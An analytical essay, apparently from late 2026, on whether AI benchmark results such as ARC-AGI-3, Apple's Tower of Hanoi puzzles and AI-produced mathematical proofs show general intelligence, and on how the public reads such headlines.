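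GPT-6 Astra gained even more from the adapted harness, which ARC Prize calls a "Provider Adapter". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores at six levels of reasoning effort. The model scored 96.7% with the adapted harness even when reasoning effort was set to "none", but only 62.7% with the standard harness at the highest setting. On this test, letting the model keep track of its work helped more than having it reason longer.

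The adapter doesn't contain the solutions to the games, and the model is the same in both conditions, so the high score with the adapter is good evidence that the model can learn unfamiliar games when it has a working memory. Human testers also remembered what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so in that respect the adapted harness gives the fairer comparison with people. On the standard harness, the model must also decide what to write down. ARC Prize reasonably thinks that a future AGI should be able to do this, but it is an additional skill.

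The choice of harness also affects which company appears to be ahead.

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize's results page doesn't label the harness used for Claude's 97.7%, but it was presumably adapted, as it was for the other two models. The three models' scores are within three points of one another when each keeps its memory the way its developer intended, but 31 points apart when they all use the same simple software. The right-hand column is more useful to a customer who wants to know what the products can do, while the other column better shows which model performs best with little support.

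Other harnesses do include human knowledge of the test. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game TR87 from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out software made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, if testers report the settings and the cost.

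Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, compare the program's predictions with what happens, and plan its moves inside the program. This is a general method of investigation, but they reported the score only for the public games. They also used a stronger model or setting to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, so the 99% partly reflects selection.

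### How the companies used the scores

Companies have used ARC results in product launches since at least December 2024, when the ARC Prize foundation presented o3's score alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at a company event. The foundation also wrote in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that it was excited to work with OpenAI on the next tests. That relationship gives readers some reason for caution, though the foundation has since published results that OpenAI disliked.

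In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". News reports often compared this with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's did not. On the standard harness Astra scored 62.7%, which was still a large increase. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison.

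An earlier comparison reported by The Decoder had Sol beating Claude Opus 5 by 38.3% to 30.2%, but the scores weren't comparable because Sol had played the easier public games and Opus the private ones.

ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on the day of the launch and said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agreed that the result was impressive but not proof of AGI, and disputed claims to the contrary by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Marcus considered the key question to be how robust the ability would be outside such tests.

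The score also leaves out computing costs. Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817 for 55 private games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. But the foundation measures efficiency by counting actions, and by that measure the model was more efficient than people. At the highest reasoning setting, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

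### Sound design or a moving target

The creators have made different claims for the three versions. Chollet argued in 2019 that ARC could measure a human-like form of general fluid intelligence, meaning the ability to reason about new problems. The foundation designed ARC-AGI-2 to test longer chains of reasoning, and ARC-AGI-3 to test whether AI can explore, set goals and plan. It says the whole series measures the "residual gap" between AI and human-level general intelligence, a gap it calls "definitionally a moving target". It defines human-level general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

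Replacing a saturated version is sensible, especially since developers are more likely each year to have trained for it. The foundation also kept to its statement at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that beating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) likewise reports Chollet's view that solving ARC is a necessary step toward AGI but isn't AGI itself.

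If that is right, failure on ARC shows that a system lacks general intelligence, while success leaves the question open. This is consistent, just as a driver can fail a test by running a red light but must do more than stop at one to pass. But the first scores on each new version are easy to misread. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". If designers look for tasks that current models fail, low scores at launch are a selection effect. They show that such tasks still exist, but not how far AI is from solving them.

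When ARC-AGI-3 launched, AI scored below 1%. Its creators saw this as a sign of how far AI remained from human-like adaptability, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. The foundation had also expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game, but it acknowledged in September that frontier models had not followed this pattern.

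How long each version lasts is more informative than its first scores. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before o3 scored 87.5%. Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 in June 2026, about 15 months after the test appeared. ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than half as long, at least with the adapted harness. It seems to be getting harder to design puzzles that ordinary people can solve and AI can't, which is evidence of progress.

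The rules for ARC-AGI-3 also changed, though in the companies' favour. In its March paper, the foundation said that official scores would use no special harness. After the dispute with OpenAI, it began publishing results from both harnesses. The correction was fair, but readers need to know about it when they compare a March score with a November one.

According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027 and will test the "invention gap", the organisers' term for tasks that require new ideas. Ordinary people may also find these tasks difficult, in which case the series will lose the simple contrast between people and machines that made it persuasive.

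### Apple's Tower of Hanoi

Sceptics have also made headlines with puzzles. In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, river crossing, checker jumping and stacking blocks. Gary Marcus titled a post about the paper "A knockout blow for LLMs?" (LLMs are large language models).

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *N* disks, the player moves the top *N* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the *N* − 1 on top of it. The shortest solution therefore has 2^*N* − 1 moves, roughly doubling with each extra disk. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and fifteen take 32,767.

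Apple's researchers could thus make the puzzle longer without changing its rules. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks. Beyond a certain point, they also wrote less reasoning as the puzzle got longer. The researchers took these results as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

One objection was that the models had run out of room to write the answer. This is a serious problem for fifteen disks, and Apple's researchers removed versions with more than twelve from the experiment. But they replied that lack of room could not explain the failures at eight disks, and their reply is convincing about the smaller puzzles. The eight-disk answers fitted well within the limit, and the first wrong move came at around the 40th of 255.

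But an early mistake doesn't show that a model lacks the right method. Suppose it has a 99% chance of getting each move right, and a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. It would solve the seven-disk puzzle 28% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time, and the ten-disk puzzle about once in 30,000 attempts. Accuracy would seem to collapse even though the error rate per move stayed the same. A person who had to write down all 255 moves for eight disks without looking at any pegs would probably make a mistake too. This calculation doesn't explain why the models wrote less on the longer puzzles, which is the more interesting part of Apple's result.

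*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for fifteen disks, instead of listing the moves. In preliminary tests they were very accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have reproduced the program from their training data. The result shows that they could produce the right method, while Apple had tested whether they could carry it out themselves for hundreds of steps.

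The comment also argued that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, each move follows from a simple rule. Other puzzles have short solutions but require searching among many possible moves. A model might therefore make a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi and still fail a puzzle that needs far fewer.

The river-crossing test had a worse fault, because some of its puzzles had no solution. Pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, and nobody may be left with someone else's partner unless their own partner is there. Six or more pairs can't all get across if the boat holds only three people. Apple's researchers included such cases and counted the models' failures on them as mistakes, so a model that correctly recognised the puzzle as impossible would have got no credit.

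*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the two disputed tests. Models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work through it in stages, so the length of the answer did not fully explain their failures. They did solve river crossings with more than 100 pairs, when the puzzles had a solution. The results supported Apple's finding that 2025 models were weak at long, exact procedures, but not its river-crossing result.

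### What current models do

Published scores for late-2026 models on Apple's exact puzzles are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6.2 Astra, using the adapted harness, completes every game without being told the rules. Apple gave the models it tested the rules of the Tower of Hanoi at the start. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*, which requires a very long series of actions.

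In these tasks, unlike Apple's, the model sees the result of each action before it chooses the next, so it can notice a mistake and recover. In a written list of moves, one wrong move invalidates the rest. The evidence from games therefore makes it likely that current models could solve an eight-disk tower one move at a time, but it doesn't show how many disks they could manage in a single written answer. That limit matters little when models have a programming tool, since they could already write the necessary program in 2025.

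## Whether solving such problems shows general intelligence

Nobody would call a program intelligent just for solving an eight-disk tower, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis tempts people to conclude much more. Joseph Howlett, a journalist who covers mathematics, says in Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* that AI companies have fixated on the subject as the next way to prove that language models can think. Written out in steps, the argument from a proof to general intelligence is:

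1. People need general intelligence to solve these problems.
2. The AI system solved them.
3. Whatever abilities a task requires of people, it also requires of machines.
4. So the AI system has general intelligence.

The conclusion follows if the first three statements are true. That makes this a better argument than one that mathematicians have been passing around: AlphaZero solved Go, Go is a game, mathematics is a game too, and so AI will solve mathematics. As an essay in Boston Review points out, that argument lacks the premise that what is true of one game is true of every other.

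"General intelligence" here means the ability to do well on a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Some people set a stricter standard. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to have the abilities humans have, and complains that today's systems lack consistent generality. The AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) thinks the public takes AGI to mean computers as intelligent as people that can do most or all knowledge work. A system that is good at many things but erratic could meet the first definition but not Hassabis's.

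### What the problems require of people

People who prove research theorems can nearly always do many other things, such as follow a contract or learn a card game. A proof is therefore good evidence of a person's general ability, but it doesn't show that finding it required all those other abilities. Kasparov overlooked this when he assumed that a machine able to beat the chess champion would also write the best plays.

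Research mathematics draws on more abilities than chess does. A mathematician has to pick a method from many fields, notice when a plan isn't working, and keep a long argument consistent. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture used number theory to answer a question about points in a plane, and chess never requires that kind of connection between fields. It is reasonable to say that people need broad reasoning ability for this work, but the breadth is all within one subject. Proving a theorem doesn't require judging another person's mood, or acting on incomplete information without ever finding out whether the decision was right.

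A person who writes a proof also shows that they understood something. Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, argues that the purpose of papers is to certify that a mathematician practised the subject in its deepest form and came to understand a piece of it completely. With AI, a person can present a proof without understanding it. Weinreich compares this person to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure to get one win and one loss, or two draws, but nobody would take the win as a sign of skill. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, makes the same point about students, who can now hand in correct work without the struggle that normally produces understanding.

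### What "the AI system" was

Computers have checked many of the proofs, so there is little doubt that the problems were solved. But "the AI system" has referred to very different combinations of machines and people. For the Navier–Stokes equations, it was about 10,000 agents, with OpenAI's staff moving ideas between them. For the Riemann hypothesis, it was Claude together with Levent Alpöge. If these cases show general intelligence, some of that intelligence belonged to the people.

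Cases with little human help are better evidence. In May 2026 the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers reported in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* that the model had produced PhD-level research in about an hour, with no serious mathematical input from him. Weinreich describes a cleaner comparison. Ronnie Cheng had finished a paper in matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics, and before releasing it he gave the same project to an AI system called Danus. Cheng and two co-authors report that Danus solved the problem and wrote an equivalent proof without access to Cheng's. One project can't give a success rate, but this was an ordinary research problem, and the human solution could not have leaked.

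### Whether machines need the same abilities

The third premise is the weakest. A calculator can multiply two eight-digit numbers without the concentration and good memory that a child would need. Deep Blue won at chess by a brute-force search that no human player could carry out. So whether language models' proofs show general intelligence depends partly on how the models find them.

Gowers (2026) took up this question in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, a few days after OpenAI announced its ten results of August 2026. Gowers begins by noting that the models certainly know a vast amount of mathematics and work fast enough to try many approaches that fail. Good human mathematicians rely more on what Gowers calls a "nose", a sense of whether an approach is making progress, which lets them abandon most attempts early.

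The ability to judge which steps are promising greatly shortens the search for a proof. Suppose a proof takes ten steps, with ten plausible options at each. There are ten billion possible routes, which a fast machine might get through, but a mathematician who can dismiss all but two options at each step has only 1,024 to consider. If the proof takes twenty steps, the mathematician has about a million routes and the machine has 10^20, far too many to search. A machine without this judgment could therefore look brilliant on problems with short proofs and still be unable to solve those with longer ones.

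Two observations in August supported this picture. Experts who studied the new solutions were often amazed at first, then realised that a suitable specialist with a small hint could have found them. Nearly all the most famous results were also examples or counterexamples, which require only one object and, as The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* puts it, "permission to keep guessing until you have it". Gowers noted that models could prove difficult general statements too. A fast, well-read machine is better suited to trying standard examples in turn or picking one at random, which requires little judgement, than to making a guess, working out why it fails and using the diagnosis to improve it.

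Gowers's own conversations with ChatGPT supported the same conclusion. It often reported that it had reduced an open problem to a narrower, more precise question. This sounded promising at first, but no longer did after it had happened five times without progress.

Later famous results went beyond counterexamples. The Riemann hypothesis concerns infinitely many zeros, and OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication shows that no method can have an exponent below 2.25. Guessing until something works could not have settled either question. It is less clear that the models had developed a sense of where to look, since much of that judgement in the Riemann work came from Alpöge.

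By the looser definition, a machine that does well on a wide range of tasks has general intelligence, even if it does them differently from a person. But how it solves problems affects what we can infer from a proof. We can guess from a person's proof how well they would do at other work, because the same mind does both. A machine may have reached the proof in a different way, so we have to test its other work directly.

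### What a score measures

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. A vocabulary test is a fair rough measure of a child's intelligence, because children who reason well and read a lot tend to pick up more words. A dictionary contains all the answers without being intelligent. The test is valid for children because of how they learn words, so researchers would have to establish its validity again for anything that learns differently.

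The same applies to the International Mathematical Olympiad. Many of its medallists became outstanding mathematicians, so a medal helps predict how a teenager will do in mathematics later. But that record comes entirely from people, and Kimi K3's good Olympiad score did not predict how a harness built on it would do in First Proof.

Jiang and colleagues argue against ranking achievements in one order, even within mathematics. They describe a benchmark score, a contribution to a shared library of formal proofs, a completed formalisation project and a claim to have solved an open problem as "different achievements, rather than successive levels on a single capability scale". An open problem, for example, raises questions about earlier literature and importance that don't come up on a benchmark. Their view counts against the common tendency to rank school problems lowest, then the Olympiad,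 then open problems, with general intelligence as the next level.

A test can also become less valid once people aim at the score. This is Goodhart's law, which began as an economist's observation about monetary policy. Tao quotes its best-known wording as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Suppose two companies start with equally capable models. A month of general training adds one point to a model's mathematics score and one point to its ability at everything else, while a month of preparation for that kind of test adds three points to the score and nothing elsewhere. After ten months, the model prepared for the test would have gained thirty points in mathematics and the generally trained model ten, so anyone choosing by score would pick the model that had improved at nothing else.

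Tao applies the law to mathematics. Mathematicians want to solve problems, but they also want to develop theories, train students, understand the world and build a shared body of knowledge. These goals used to advance together. Somebody who solved a hard problem usually had to invent a technique, other people worked on it, students learned it, and it ended up in textbooks. Mathematicians could therefore count solved problems and assume they were making progress on the other goals too.

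Tao thinks AI is especially likely to break this connection because generative AI "optimizes for the appearance of a satisfactory output", which makes it unusually good at scoring well on a measure without achieving what people care about. He also points to the industry's financial incentives, which reward "demonstrable, quotable, benchmarkable achievement", such as solved problems rather than well-taught students. Machines may then produce proofs faster than people can check them, write them up readably, understand them and work them into the standard theory.

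In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis suggests that theorems were never a very good proxy even for human work. Bessis's best theorem came on the morning of a last invited talk, appeared as an informal remark on the final slide, and never became a paper.

When a company pursues famous proofs for publicity, Goodhart's law applies, and the proofs become weaker evidence of other abilities because the company had strong reasons to develop theorem proving in particular. The theorems are still true, and it is much harder to get a false proof past Lean than past a human grader.

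### Defining "narrow pattern reuse"

Critics often say that the models only reuse patterns from their training data. *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* (2025) argues that because models learn from human data, they cannot generate knowledge outside it, and that they reach new ideas "through extrapolation, not discovery from first principles". This version of the claim is hard to test because a critic can describe any new proof, however surprising, as an extrapolation from something.

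One way to test the claim that an AI system relies on narrow pattern reuse is to compare it with human experts on two sets of problems. Researchers could assemble 50 problems whose main method already appears in a published solution to a similar problem, and 50 without such a precedent. The claim would be supported if the system solved problems in the first set but did far worse, relative to the experts, on the second. For example, if experts solved 40% of the first set and 20% of the second, model scores of 60% and 2% would support the claim, while scores of 60% and 30% would count against it.

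The comparison with specialists is essential because people also depend on precedents. Richard Schwartz was talking about human solvers when he predicted that knowing his earlier proof would save years of work on First Proof's Möbius band problem. Nearly every working mathematician would count as a narrow reuser of patterns if the only test were whether performance dropped without a precedent.

The definition also distinguishes cases that critics tend to treat alike. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, sorted that summer's AI results into counterexamples and novel applications of known techniques that experts "either did not know or did not think of using". Translating Schwartz's proof almost line by line is narrow reuse, but human mathematicians win prizes for broader reuse, such as applying a number theory tool to a geometry problem where nobody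 had thought to use it.

Running the test would be difficult because outsiders can't see what the models have read. Gowers notes that when a model has an idea that looks like the product of deep thought, it may have borrowed the idea from a similar human argument in the literature. He suggests using weaker models that developers have partly shielded from mathematical literature, and testing which problems in a carefully designed set they can solve. He would also like to see the effect of penalising a model during training for exploring too many dead ends, which might force it to learn to recognise promising approaches.

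### The case for generality

The best argument that AI models have general intelligence is the range of what they can do, more than the difficulty. A single model can now do many kinds of work, unlike the champion programs for chess and Go. GPT-6 Astra wrote proofs in Lean, solved unpublished research problems in ordinary prose, and learned the video games of ARC-AGI-3 without instructions. OpenAI's ten August results covered subjects including group theory, sphere packing and the colouring of networks. OpenAI says most of its October results needed only one prompt, so in those cases nobody guided the model through the subject.

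This is strong evidence against the idea that each success is a separate trick, since very few human mathematicians could contribute to so many fields, but it is mostly evidence about tasks that share certain features. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic about language models, replied to Gowers in September that current systems can find new solutions only where the problem is easy to express in symbols, manipulating symbols is enough for the reasoning, and a computer can check the answer without people or experiments. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) records LeCun's list of the domains that qualify: mathematics, coding, and situations that ordinary software can simulate accurately. The ARC-AGI-3 games fit the last description.

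Defenders of the models can also point out that critics have kept raising their standard. When AI systems began to solve Olympiad problems, the number theorist Peter Sarnak remarked that this showed more about the competitions than about the machines. Jacob Tsimerman, his former student, asked him, "When would you change your mind?" In 2000 Alain Connes called the seven Millennium problems "totally inaccessible to computers", but by September 2026 he was "extremely positive" about the machines' progress. In March 2026 Martin Hairer said he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing "a genuinely new idea and/or concept", according to The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). Two months later many mathematicians thought the method of the unit distance proof was new. Gowers admitted in May that people had at first been able to laugh off the solutions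 of Erdős problems, and that everyone now had to raise their assessments.

Critics who demand a harder test after a machine passes the old one aren't always evading the result, though some of this record is embarrassing for them. Before Deep Blue, it was reasonable to think that champion-level chess required broad intelligence. The match showed that it didn't, and people who then dropped chess as a test had learned from the result. Similarly, a critic's mistake about whether a machine could prove a theorem doesn't settle how well the same machine would manage a hospital.

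Critics are fairer when they say beforehand what would persuade them, as Gowers did in August. He would accept that models had reached human level on a much wider class of problems if they began to prove theorems by methods that are new and surprising, hard to find by accident, and natural in hindsight. His example was the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, a question about large sets of points with no three in a line. The solution far surpassed the previous bounds with a technique unlike anything he had considered, and quickly led to much further work. The Riemann proof might qualify, but nobody can tell whether its method is natural until somebody understands it.

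OpenAI's Noam Brown, who helps build the models, described a remaining gap in August, saying that "Astra isn’t building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures", according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Controlled tests have not yet measured these parts of research.

### Uneven ability

*The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, written by the mathematics professor Vatter after the 2025 Olympiad, describes "sharp peaks and valleys" in the models' performance, whereas students do steadily worse as problems get harder. Vatter had spent several years trying to use language models for research, and found that the same model could solve a problem that takes people years of study to approach and then make mistakes in basic logic. Models have improved a great deal since then, but newer figures still show large differences between tasks.

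The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. If it knew the answers to 60 questions out of 100, it would answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and decline to answer about 16. Recognizing what you don't know is a basic part of doing well on unfamiliar tasks. Guessing does little harm in mathematics when the proof checker Lean rejects the bad guesses, but a customer asking about a medicine has no such filter. Strong models can avoid guessing this often, since the firm had measured a rate of only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon a month earlier.

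OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the company's own research tasks it gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Yet a month earlier, agents from the same company had settled a question about fluids that specialists had worked on for generations.

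This contrast looks larger than it is because we hear about the best mathematical results but the average office results. OpenAI's model got a result on about 9% of the open problems it tried that autumn, so its agents were much more reliable at the routine work. Still, a competent researcher finishes most two-to-four-hour tasks and never solves a Millennium problem, while the agents fail at about half of those tasks and have solved one. A machine's success on a very hard task therefore doesn't tell us that it can do easier ones, as it usually would with a person.

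The figures also don't fully fit LeCun's rule. He lists coding as a suitable domain, yet the code for serving models had the lowest success rate. Monitoring a training run, which has nothing like a proof checker, had the highest. Perhaps serving code is hard to test outside a large live system, or perhaps monitoring is easier. Either way, whether a computer can check the answer explains only part of the difference in success rates.

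Uneven ability doesn't by itself rule out general intelligence, because people are uneven too. Many excellent mathematicians can't cook, but most of them could learn in a few weeks, so the gap reflects practice more than capability. The gaps in AI systems also close, though usually because a company trains a new version. OpenAI's 46% was up from 23% in March. The systems of late 2026 fall short of Hassabis's definition, which requires consistency, but they have a good deal of general intelligence by the looser one. The disagreement is mostly about how wide the range of tasks has to be.

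### Whether mathematical skill carries over

The companies' case for working on mathematics depends on transfer, meaning that training on one kind of task improves performance on another. OpenAI used the same training system for its 2025 Olympiad model and its general-purpose agent. This is not evidence of transfer, because one method can teach several skills separately, as AlphaZero's did with chess, shogi and Go.

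To find out whether training on mathematics improves a model's other abilities, researchers would have to take two copies of the same model, train one further on mathematics and the other equally on something else, and then test both on tasks neither had practised, such as legal analysis or planning. Comparing a newer model with an older one can't replace this experiment. OpenAI's models got much better at both mathematics and office research between March and October 2026, but the company was working on both at once.

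A single ability may underlie a model's scores on all benchmarks. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a "general factor", a single number for each person that accounts for much of the variation across tests. The same calculation can be done for AI models, using many models' scores on many benchmarks. If one number per model predicted most of those scores, a high mathematics score would be good evidence of high scores on other benchmarks.

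When models' scores on different tests rise together, that is only limited evidence that a single general ability is the cause. Rich schools tend to have better orchestras and better swimming teams than poor schools, but not because playing the violin helps children swim. In the same way, companies with more computing power and data can improve each skill separately, and the scores will still rise together. A fairer test compares models of similar size and date. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are almost level on ARC-AGI-3 when both use adapted harnesses, but they differ widely in how often they guess. Two models are too few to estimate a general factor, but they show that leading models can score almost the same on one test and still differ greatly in a quality that users care about.

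### Sarnak's AlphaZero Test

Several people have proposed tests that would be harder to pass by recombining published work. In Sarnak's test, a machine must decide the Ramanujan conjecture without any human theory. Gamburd traces the test to a lecture in Bangalore in January 2025.

A school student can understand Ramanujan's conjecture, though not the known proof. It concerns the infinite product *x*(1 − *x*)^24(1 − *x*²)^24(1 − *x*³)^24⋯. When this is multiplied out, the number in front of *x*^*n* is called τ(*n*). Ramanujan conjectured that for every prime *p*, the size of τ(*p*) is at most 2*p*^(11/2). For example, τ(2) = −24 and τ(3) = 252, well within the limits of about 90.5 and 842.

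Sarnak expects the machine to fail here and on most theorems whose proofs depend on what mathematicians call theories, the systems of concepts that let people understand and communicate ideas. He thinks AI will produce "elementary statistical derivatives" of existing theories, much as the chess program Stockfish extends what human players knew. Gamburd puts OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in this category because the agents started from the published work of Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and others. If Sarnak is wrong, he says, we will know that important statements are true without understanding why, and "will have to rethink what mathematics is".

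Researchers have already run a similar test on a much smaller scale. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) describes an agent that starts with only axioms and rules of inference and builds its own library of theorems. It discovered tens of thousands of theorems and proved problems that people had written as a benchmark. When the researchers gave some of its theorems to a language model as hints, the model proved more. These problems are much easier than Ramanujan's, but the experiment shows that a machine can find theorems people consider meaningful without reading any human mathematics.

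Sarnak's test is not really a test of general intelligence. The agent built by Ota and colleagues works only within one formal system. A much stronger version that settled the Ramanujan conjecture might be just as narrow, as AlphaZero is. Failure would be equally hard to interpret, since no human has proved the conjecture from nothing either. Pierre Deligne, who proved it, built on the work of several generations. The test would be a good measure of how far a machine depends on human theories, which is what Sarnak and the optimists disagree about.

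The Birch Test, named after the mathematician Bryan Birch, measures something closer to ordinary research. *Mathematics* (2025) gives its conditions for an AI-guided discovery: no human may choose the data, literature or algorithm, an expert must find the result meaningful, and the result must matter to other scientists. The Riemann proof meets the last condition but fails the first because Alpöge steered the work.

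### Hassabis's test with knowledge up to 1911

Hassabis would train an AI system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said. Unlike Sarnak, he would include everything a well-informed physicist of the time could have read. That included special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces, and Einstein's idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable in a small enough region. The system would have to connect these ideas and then find the equations.

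The test has a clear criterion for success. Astronomers had known since the 19th century that Mercury's orbit turns faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 seconds of arc per century. Einstein's theory gives this figure without adjustment, and a machine's theory would have to do the same. It could also be checked against later observations that the machine had not been given.

Running the test would be harder. Developers would have to remove every later text, including reprints of old papers with modern notes, and what remained might be too little to train a language model well. A prompt that asked for a theory of gravity based on curved space would give the machine the central idea. Even a request to improve on Newton would direct it to the problem, whereas Einstein had to decide for himself that the problem was worth years of work.

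A machine that passed would have replaced the basic concepts of a science, which no AI system had clearly done by late 2026. That would be far better evidence of invention than solving another conjecture, though Hassabis's own definition of AGI would still require the machine to be good at everything else. Failing would be only weak evidence that a machine lacked general intelligence, because hardly any physicist working in 1911 could have passed, and nobody doubts that those physicists had it.

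## What the public infers from the headlines

Specialists can argue about what a proof shows because they know something about how the machine found it, but most people see only the headline. A headline distorts their idea of AI only if they see it, believe it, extend it to abilities it doesn't mention, and end up with a less accurate picture than before. Experimenters have studied the third step in some detail, but no published study appears to follow all four for a mathematics headline.

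### What newspapers tell their readers

News about AI is less prone to hype than its reputation suggests, according to most recent studies. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen's *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that three leading US dailies tended to be cautious and to write more about everyday uses than speculative futures. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a more critical approach than expected in one newspaper each from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between 2020 and 2023. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American coverage leaned further towards warnings than coverage elsewhere, largely because North American news is more negative in general. However, a study reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) found that Chinese state-aligned media hardly mentioned risks. Older research also describes an uncritical press. The Reuters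 Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reviews studies that mostly predate the boom in generative AI, including one that found very few critical voices in Canada's established media.

But these studies measure tone, and a gloomy article can still exaggerate what AI can do. A headline about AI putting every mathematician out of work is negative, but it also implies that AI is extremely capable.

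Vicsek and colleagues found that articles were more positive in tone when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools, as is often the case on the day a company releases a proof. *AnthroScore* (2024), which measures how far a text's wording treats a system as a person, found that news headlines treated systems this way more than research paper abstracts did. The verbs it lists for headlines include "beat" and "fool".

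Readers may also see a claim without seeing its correction. The mathematician David Bessis told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a casual tweet claiming a big proof would naturally go viral, and asked what incentive anyone then had "to sort out the mess".

### Belief and worry

There is little direct evidence on whether people believe exaggerated AI news. *The hype effect* describes an experiment in which 622 Americans each watched one of ten videos about AI in self-driving cars or finance, with different amounts of exaggeration. The researchers measured how credible the viewers found scientists, journalists and news sources, but not how capable the viewers thought the AI was.

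Surveys of public opinion often ask about attitudes, such as worry or support for regulation, which are a poor guide to beliefs about AI's ability. One person may worry about AI in hospitals because she thinks it will soon outperform doctors, and another because he thinks it will make stupid mistakes, but both would give the same answer. Share prices are also a poor guide. Anthropic's shares fell by about 12% on the day of the Riemann announcement (Lee, *Anthropic mathematician claims to prove Riemann hypothesis*, 2026), but investors can hardly have concluded that Claude was worse at mathematics than they had thought.

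To measure beliefs about ability, researchers have to ask people for a checkable prediction, such as how many restaurant bills out of 100 a chatbot would add up correctly. Several experiments have done this.

### What people conclude from one answer

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) draws on 18,972 judgements collected from people recruited online. Each person estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, including mathematics, law, literature and logic puzzles.

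For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. People found an answer informative only if the two questions seemed related, so the researchers had to search for pairs that would produce a change. This counts against the idea that people who hear of an AI's proof conclude that AI is good at everything. Somebody who reads about the Riemann hypothesis may expect the same system to be good at physics but draw no conclusion about how well it judges novels.

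People were more likely to revise an estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%), according to a statistical model the researchers trained on the responses.

People often made inferences that seemed sensible but were wrong. Meta's model Llama-2 correctly answered a question about saving and spending in economics, which made people more confident that it could do a sum that comes to −3, but it got the sum wrong. It also correctly answered that Hume based morality on sympathy, but failed to identify stabbing someone as clearly immoral when the other option was taking away a child's games as a punishment.

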